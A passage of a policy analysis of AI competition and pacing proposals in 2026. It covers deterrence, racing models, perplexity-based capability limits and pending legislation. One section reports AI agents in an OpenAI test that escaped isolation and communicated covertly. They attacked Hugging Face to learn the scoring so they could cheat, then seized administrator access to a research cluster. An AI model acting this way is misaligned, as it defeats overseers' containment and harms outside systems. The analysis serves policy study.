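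Spreading a project over several sites makes it harder to stop by force. Parrack estimates that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so destroying one of ten equal data centres would slow research by only about 5%. An attacker would have to destroy eight to halve its speed, and attacking that many at once is on the top step of the ladder. Corrupted data, stolen credentials and disloyal staff could affect all ten sites together, so dispersal protects much better against missiles than against covert sabotage.

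But covert sabotage is poorly suited to deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault. A government that mistakes sabotage for a fault will repair the damage and carry on, and one that expects sabotage may blame its rival for a real fault. Open attacks are a clearer warning but are more likely to start a war. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM the sabotage may be the first attack, and its victim may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

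Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as an account of what a frightened government might do than as a stable form of deterrence. Still, a small chance that a rival would sabotage the leading country's AI projects could outweigh the benefit of a slightly longer lead.

### Reassuring a rival

A leading state could reduce the danger without giving up its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They note that experts disagree sharply about how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely.

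A rival will see American AI as a mortal threat only if it believes that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy or subjugate the rival. Suppose the rival puts the first at 50%, the second at 50% if the first is true, and the third at 50% if both are. The combined chance is 12.5%, above the 10% threshold in the earlier example. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 30%, the combined chance falls to 7.5% and the rival holds back. Partial reassurance can be enough, and it may need to last only until the rival catches up.

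Promises are hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that matters to the United States now might matter little once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. A future president might also have different aims, or the prospect of dominance might change the current president's aims. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal that require the sender to give something up.

| Signal | When the state bears the cost | Example | Main weakness |
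|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models obey published limits | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | An aggressive state would pay too |
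| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | The deposit may be too small |

Suppose that avoiding an attack and using AI peacefully is worth 20 to any leading state, and that dominating its rivals is worth 100 to an aggressive one. Both kinds of state would pay a sunk cost of 15 to prevent an attack, so paying it doesn't show which kind a state is. If the cost were 30, only the aggressive state would pay it. If the state instead put down a deposit that it would forfeit by turning on its rivals, then above 80 even an aggressive state would do better by keeping its promise to use AI peacefully.

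Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips as a deposit to back a promise. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Unlike money, chips can stay in deposit indefinitely while still earning revenue. The main problems are that a dominant state might take the chips back by force, and that any deposit it would agree to might be trivial compared with what it could gain. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything so drastic today.

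More modest steps include writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. A law on first strikes would need careful wording. One earlier bill would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers or be over in a day. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for secret AI weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons are close.

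A stronger guarantee would make domination impossible. For example, a government could build AI that always refuses to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse that reliably, or how to show a rival that no other model exists that would help. The AI might also help invent an ordinary technology that the government could then use to dominate.

Government promises would also have to cover companies, since Chinese military researchers treated the victories of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the best human Go players as evidence of American state power. No single measure is likely to persuade a rival that expects the worst. The case for restraint is that most rivals will be less certain than that, and that the less demanding measures would sacrifice far less than a war would.

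### Racing and losing control

A state that no rival attacks may still rush its AI programme so much that it loses control of it. Roussel and colleagues, who assign racing a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model, build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the 2016 model, several teams compete to build superintelligence first. Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − h if a rival wins safely and 0 in a catastrophe, where h measures hostility between the teams.

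Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − h). The follower stays behind if s(1 − h) is at least s − Δ, so the highest level of safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ / h

If the teams are bitter enemies (h = 1) and the leader is 0.2 ahead, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of catastrophe. Halving the hostility or doubling the lead doubles the safety level it can maintain.

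Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about a rival's progress can raise the risk, because teams that can see the race is close have a strong reason to cut safety. This complicates MAIM, which relies on transparency. Inspectors could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a project obeys agreed limits, not how advanced it is.

In the 2016 model, a catastrophe is never worse than victory by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be much worse. Four variables determine whether a state should race or pause:

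- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and resources.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, measures how unclear it is what building superintelligence would take.

A state that pauses makes its AI fully safe (s = 1) but can still win. One that races accepts s = 0.85 and moves faster. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures the speed gained by racing. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

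C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

Suppose two equal states have W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing, but with a 12% chance of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile only if C is below about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, the threshold rises to 8.9. A state that pauses while its rival races cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18% and reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably win.

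The table applies the thresholds to larger leads, with W and σ unchanged. The entries are values of C.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Depends on trust | Only the follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 95% | – | – | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

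In the column headed "Depends on trust", each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause and to race if it expects the other to race. A large lead removes the leader's need for trust because it can accept the risk of pausing whatever the follower does. But the follower may then race to overtake it, unless the follower also considers losing control of AI bad enough. In this model, a lead adds security largely by letting its owner slow down, so a leader that keeps racing gives up that benefit.

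Greater uncertainty also favours pausing. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

The result depends heavily on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. A government that put the risk at 1% but expected racing to bring the same gain in speed would have thresholds of about 38 and 171. Some governments would still pause at a 1% risk, since human extinction could easily be more than 171 times as bad as winning is good.

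Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite the creation of government safety institutes and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The Pentagon's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed is evidence against this view. The model assumes that a pause removes the risk entirely and that the race ends when one side wins. Pausing would achieve less if it only halved the risk, or if the loser went on to build its own unsafe AI.

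### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents during a difficult test of hacking skills. The agents had fewer safeguards than public models and were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that the agents could pass it by cheating.

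The agents in the Hugging Face incident gained nothing from what they did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible.

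The agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The company detected them on 19 July, 11 days after they rebuilt their message board. In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent using an earlier board, but the people handling a related security incident in July didn't know how significant that was. OpenAI later quarantined the main model's weights and delayed its frontier training runs.

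Extra inference compute improved models' results in AISI's tests, but it can also make an agent more dangerous to its owner. Agents using a very large amount of reasoning drove the incident at OpenAI, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. By working together, the agents also pooled compute that OpenAI had given them for separate tasks.

This is still weak evidence that AI will escape control permanently. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, and it stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation for the safety organisation Redwood Research, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts,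 so they may have missed something. They did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI's own cluster.

The incident is stronger evidence that a developer can overestimate its own safety. A company that thinks its agents can't communicate will choose a faster schedule than one that knows they can. The incident also suggests that racing may add less speed than it does in the models, since the failure delayed OpenAI's research. If such setbacks halved the speed gained by racing, the thresholds for equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model would fall to 0.8 and 2.2, as they do when uncertainty doubles.

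Agents like these could also provoke a rival. Hugging Face is a private company, and OpenAI told it what had happened. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe that an American company had lost control of a test. Under MAIM, each government would already expect the other to hack its systems, so it could easily mistake an accident for sabotage.

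### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

AI can also do exactly what its owner asks and leave the owner less secure. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Large quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen replacements that it expects to resist them. Two of the main replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are efficient because they use lattices with a regular structure.

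One paper describes a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. The attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured part. Ignoring constants, raising n from 256 to 1,024 increases n^(log₂ n) from 2^64 to 2^100, while an attack that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^1,024. Enlarging the structured parts would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had expected.

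In practice the constants are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, found that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards this way. Older attacks need much less computation and are still impractical. The group expects the new attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

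The papers changed how much Anthropic trusts different systems. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the company now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody depended on yet. Finding weaknesses that early is almost entirely good for defenders.

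Three US government bodies said on 2 December that American AI companies had made a separate set of discoveries, finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography that people already use. The bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice it issued alone the same day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

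Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had made the discoveries. Each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics, but they don't affect NIST's new standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not name any algorithm. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

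If a country finds a flaw in encryption that its own banks, hospitals and armed forces use, anyone who steals or repeats the discovery can use it against them, whereas a flaw in a rival's radar endangers only the rival. Rivals can learn from even a vague announcement that there is a flaw to find. In the net-return formula, finding the flaw may add to S_x because the country can read more of its rivals' messages. But it may also help rivals gain the same ability, and the country with more to hide can end up worse off.

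Whether the country gains from finding the flaw depends on how quickly it can replace its encryption. Suppose that a rival working alone has a 20% chance of finding the flaw each year. A country that never looks for it and takes nine years to replace its encryption has an 87% chance of being exposed before it finishes. Suppose instead that the country finds the flaw, and leaks and hints double the rival's yearly chance to 40%. The risk of exposure is then 40% if the replacement takes one year, 78% if it takes three and 87% if it takes four. In this example, finding the flaw reduces the risk only if the country can replace its encryption in less than four years.

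Many systems will take longer to switch to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for the rest. Switching also does not protect messages that an enemy has already copied in the hope of reading them later.

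The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. The example supports both points. If the country stopped the research, it would face an 87% risk with no warning. Careful disclosure keeps the rival's yearly chance closer to 20%, and at that rate a country that found the flaw and switched within four years would face a 59% risk.

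Time may be short. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If a Chinese lab repeats the work after a similar delay, the companies' own deadline of mid-2027 may be barely early enough, and the federal deadlines will be years too late.

Labs can also share results that help defenders without giving attackers a method. CIRG asked them to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into attacking each one. Engineers have more reason to choose a scheme as a replacement if a model has failed to break it after months of attempts.

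## Proposals of 2026 to limit AI capability growth

By the time Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the encryption weaknesses, leaders of both companies had called for pacing, or deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, and that an international authority could track computing power and energy use.

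A pacing rule is a sufficiency rule for AI because it sets how much capability is enough for now. It needs a measure of capability, a threshold, a way for outsiders to verify compliance, and a reason for rivals not to exploit the restraint. McNamara's 400-megaton rule needed only a measure and a threshold, because 400 delivered megatons would still deter a Soviet Union that kept building. A country that stops improving its AI has no similar assurance that its existing systems will be enough if rivals keep improving theirs.

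### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to think that slowing AI development made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind in September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

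Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance could be verified.

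The plan is strongest on verification. Evaluators inside a company can examine both how it trains its models and the finished models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. But the three steps don't include a measure of capability or a threshold.

### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei rules out letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so without China's agreement, democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows. He also hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

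The earlier model of copying gives a rough idea of whether the lead is long enough. In that model, a leading Chinese lab's own research runs at 1/1.9 of the American speed, and it closes about 6.8% of the gap each month by copying. Let f be the American pace, with 1 as the present pace, and let g be the gap, measured in months of progress at the present pace. Then

monthly change in g = f − 1/1.9 − 0.068g

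The change is zero at the present pace and a gap of seven months. Suppose American labs would reach a critical level of capability in 12 months at the present pace. The table shows how much of their lead would remain if they slowed down and reached it later. The last column assumes that tighter export controls immediately raised their compute advantage from 3.5:1 to 9:1.

| Extra time gained | American pace | Lead on arrival, 3.5 to 1 | Lead on arrival, 9 to 1 |
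|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 2/3 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 1/2 | 2 months | 7 months |
| 24 months | 1/3 | China overtakes after 18 months | 2 months |

By this estimate, the United States could gain one extra year on its own and keep a small lead. It could gain two only if it also restricted China's compute, which helps explain why Amodei combines pacing with export controls. The model is crude and leaves out the theft of model weights.

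ChinaTalk also concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, who gets less help if the leader slows. Limits on American labs' compute, or on their use of AI for research, would therefore shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

Holding finished models back for longer might not shrink the American lead over Chinese labs. If copying American models saves Chinese labs six months and American labs delay each release by six months, the Chinese labs have roughly six months' fewer new models to learn from. However, Amodei is worried about the growth of capability inside American labs, which a release delay doesn't slow.

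### Waiting before using a new model

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself entirely without people, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

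The most specific new proposal is a compulsory waiting period. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. The article also reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

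The effect of a wait depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 90 days and keeps using the previous one during the wait. The table shows how much research progress the lab would lose over those 90 days.

| Speed-up from each new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 11% | 17% |
| 100% | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| 400% | 12% | 53% | 80% |

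A long wait therefore slows capability growth only slightly while AI contributes little to research, but slows it a great deal if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. This is useful because nobody has to forecast when rapid self-improvement will begin. Days are also easier to measure than capability. But the rule only slows growth and includes no standard for how much capability is enough. Somebody also has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and Anthropic currently makes both decisions for itself.

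Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to improve alignment and protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. In October, the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal penalties, but an outside inspection would be much better evidence.

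Embedded evaluators might fill this gap. OpenAI has made the same commitment as Anthropic, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 agreement with AI companies, recommends similar steps across the industry. According to Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the labs have so far let evaluators in but not given them everything an employee would see, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. The dual-use problem that makes inspections between governments difficult also exists between a company and its auditors.

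### OpenAI's proposed limits

Also on 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on capability itself in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits on how far AI exceeds people could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

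In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, he proposed perplexity as a yardstick in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, and the text has N tokens to predict, then

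log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

Perplexity is e raised to this power. Researchers also call log-perplexity the model's loss, and a lower figure means better predictions.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how perplexity is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model might assign probabilities of 1/4 to "really", 1/2 to "like" and 1/8 to "chocolate", each given the words before it. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. If it gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/4 instead, its perplexity would fall to about 3.2.

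OpenAI uses a test set drawn from its own code. The table lists the scores Pachocki published, with the equivalent perplexity and the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gives the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
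| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki expects this to continue but can't say which abilities will appear at which score, so a threshold is hard to justify. McNamara's table showed roughly how many people and factories each additional warhead would destroy, but nobody knows what a model at 0.70 could do that one at 0.72 could not.

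Pachocki wants labs to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Labs now monitor models partly by reading the models' written reasoning, and his example of a milestone is a successor to that method. Altman and Brockman also want the first limit to depend on how well people can monitor a model. Neither document sets the limit. Reuters noted that Pachocki's post doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

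There may be little time to settle these details. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Moving from 0.76 to the next window would take roughly three years at the earlier rate, but five or six months at the recent one. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation.

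### Comparing scores between labs

A shared limit has to mean the same thing for every lab, but log-perplexity per token depends on how a lab divides text into tokens. Suppose one lab's tokens average four bytes (a byte is roughly one character) and another's average three. If both labs' models predict the same text equally well, the first lab might report 0.76 per token and the second 0.57. A minimum of 0.70 would stop the second lab and let the first continue.

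Labs could correct for this by reporting bits per byte, which is log-perplexity divided by the product of 0.693 and the average number of bytes per token. Both labs would then report about 0.27. They would still need a common test set, and code is a poor test of a model trained mainly on prose.

Microsoft has shown that direct comparison is possible. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokens, and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use the data. If every lab had the test set, some might train on it and inflate their scores. A lab trying to stay within a limit would instead have an incentive to make its model look weaker, so an independent body should probably hold the data and run the test.

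### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but doubted the limit. On 4 December he published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The two companies' curves show how each company's loss has changed, but not which company is ahead, because the companies use different data and units.

His main objection is that loss measures a model only after pretraining, and later reinforcement learning can make the model much more capable with almost no change in loss. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, report the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

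| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

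Kaplan also warns that labs could game the measure. For example, a lab could take a tenth of the probability from every prediction and scatter it over unlikely words. That would add −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to its log-perplexity, so a model at 0.68 would score about 0.79. The model would still rank the likely words in the same order, and the lab could undo the change whenever it wanted. An evaluator with full access would probably catch such a crude trick, but would find it harder to tell whether a lab had left certain kinds of text out of pretraining to add them later.

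A limit on pretraining could also lead labs to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores or the wrong aims. Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, its most capable public model. If larger pretrained models do behave better, a cap that led labs to build smaller ones and rely more on reinforcement learning could increase the danger. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

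Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also spend the capped period looking for better training methods. Suppose labs stop at a score of 0.70 for a year but keep improving their methods as quickly as before in small experiments. If those improvements carry over to large models, the first model after the year could score about 0.54. Monitors would then face a year's progress in one step.

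These objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, which OpenAI didn't propose. Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among the measure's weaknesses, and Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Loss is still useful as an early warning because a lab can measure it before spending months finding out what a new model can do. A low loss may be reason enough to require more testing, although a model isn't necessarily safe without one.

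Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures:

- a capability score taken after all training, such as Epoch AI's index;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors;
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Evaluators inside the labs would check the results. This combination covers more of the danger, but a capability score also depends on how the tester runs the model. AISI found that models often do better with more tokens, so a limit would have to set the token budget as well as the score. Neither OpenAI nor Kaplan has published a number at which labs should stop.

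Counting compute, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, would not avoid the problem, because better methods can raise capability while compute stays below a fixed limit. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

### Doubts about companies setting the pace

Both companies would gain from rules that slowed their competitors, and both continue to build quickly. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's actions that fit badly with restraint. The list includes compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the company's removal of its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic had also drafted a bill that would have overridden much state law.

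Amodei responded by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or time, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may give up some revenue for safety and still be unwilling to give up its lead. Competition gives every other lab the same incentive. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards.

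Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Zvi agrees on both points but doubts that risk reports and tests will restrain a company that treats them as paperwork.

### Governments and rivals

President Trump believes that whoever wins in AI wins overall, which leaves little reason to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing is most attractive when the winner takes everything, but even then two equal states would both pause if they thought losing control was bad enough. Trump's view therefore rules out a pause only if he also thinks the danger is fairly small.

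His administration has gone further than that view suggests. Besides the accord with AI companies, it took steps during a Chinese state visit in September to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help either government explain that an attack by runaway agents was an accident, though it would not limit AI capabilities or verify any limits. China has not agreed to match an American slowdown, so pacing still depends on the American lead.

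By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison published that month by the publication Transformer. Britain has proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

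| Proposal | What it would limit or require | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Commerce Department regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, if the government requires them | Government evaluators inside companies |
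| Manchester Compact | Human oversight and disclosure of risks and incidents | Independent checks, not yet specified |

Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit the speed of development directly. The MONITOR Act would control releases, so a lab could still use an unapproved model for its own research, where Amodei thinks the danger is growing. The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to solving the verification problem, because its evaluators would work for the government and would not need a company's invitation.

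Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent rate, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models would fall by about 0.23 in that time, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Any threshold Congress wrote into the law today could be out of date before anyone enforced it. A law that let a regulator set and revise the threshold would stay current longer, but it would also give companies more opportunity to lobby for a higher one.

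The Manchester Compact is the only one of the four proposals under which rival governments would accept the same rules. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced on 30 November that Britain would pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. The compact has no capability threshold, so neither country would have to give up a lead to sign it. That makes agreement easier, but both could comply while racing as fast as before. Its independent checks could still be valuable if they gave each government a tested way to see inside the other's AI projects before the two negotiated a limit.
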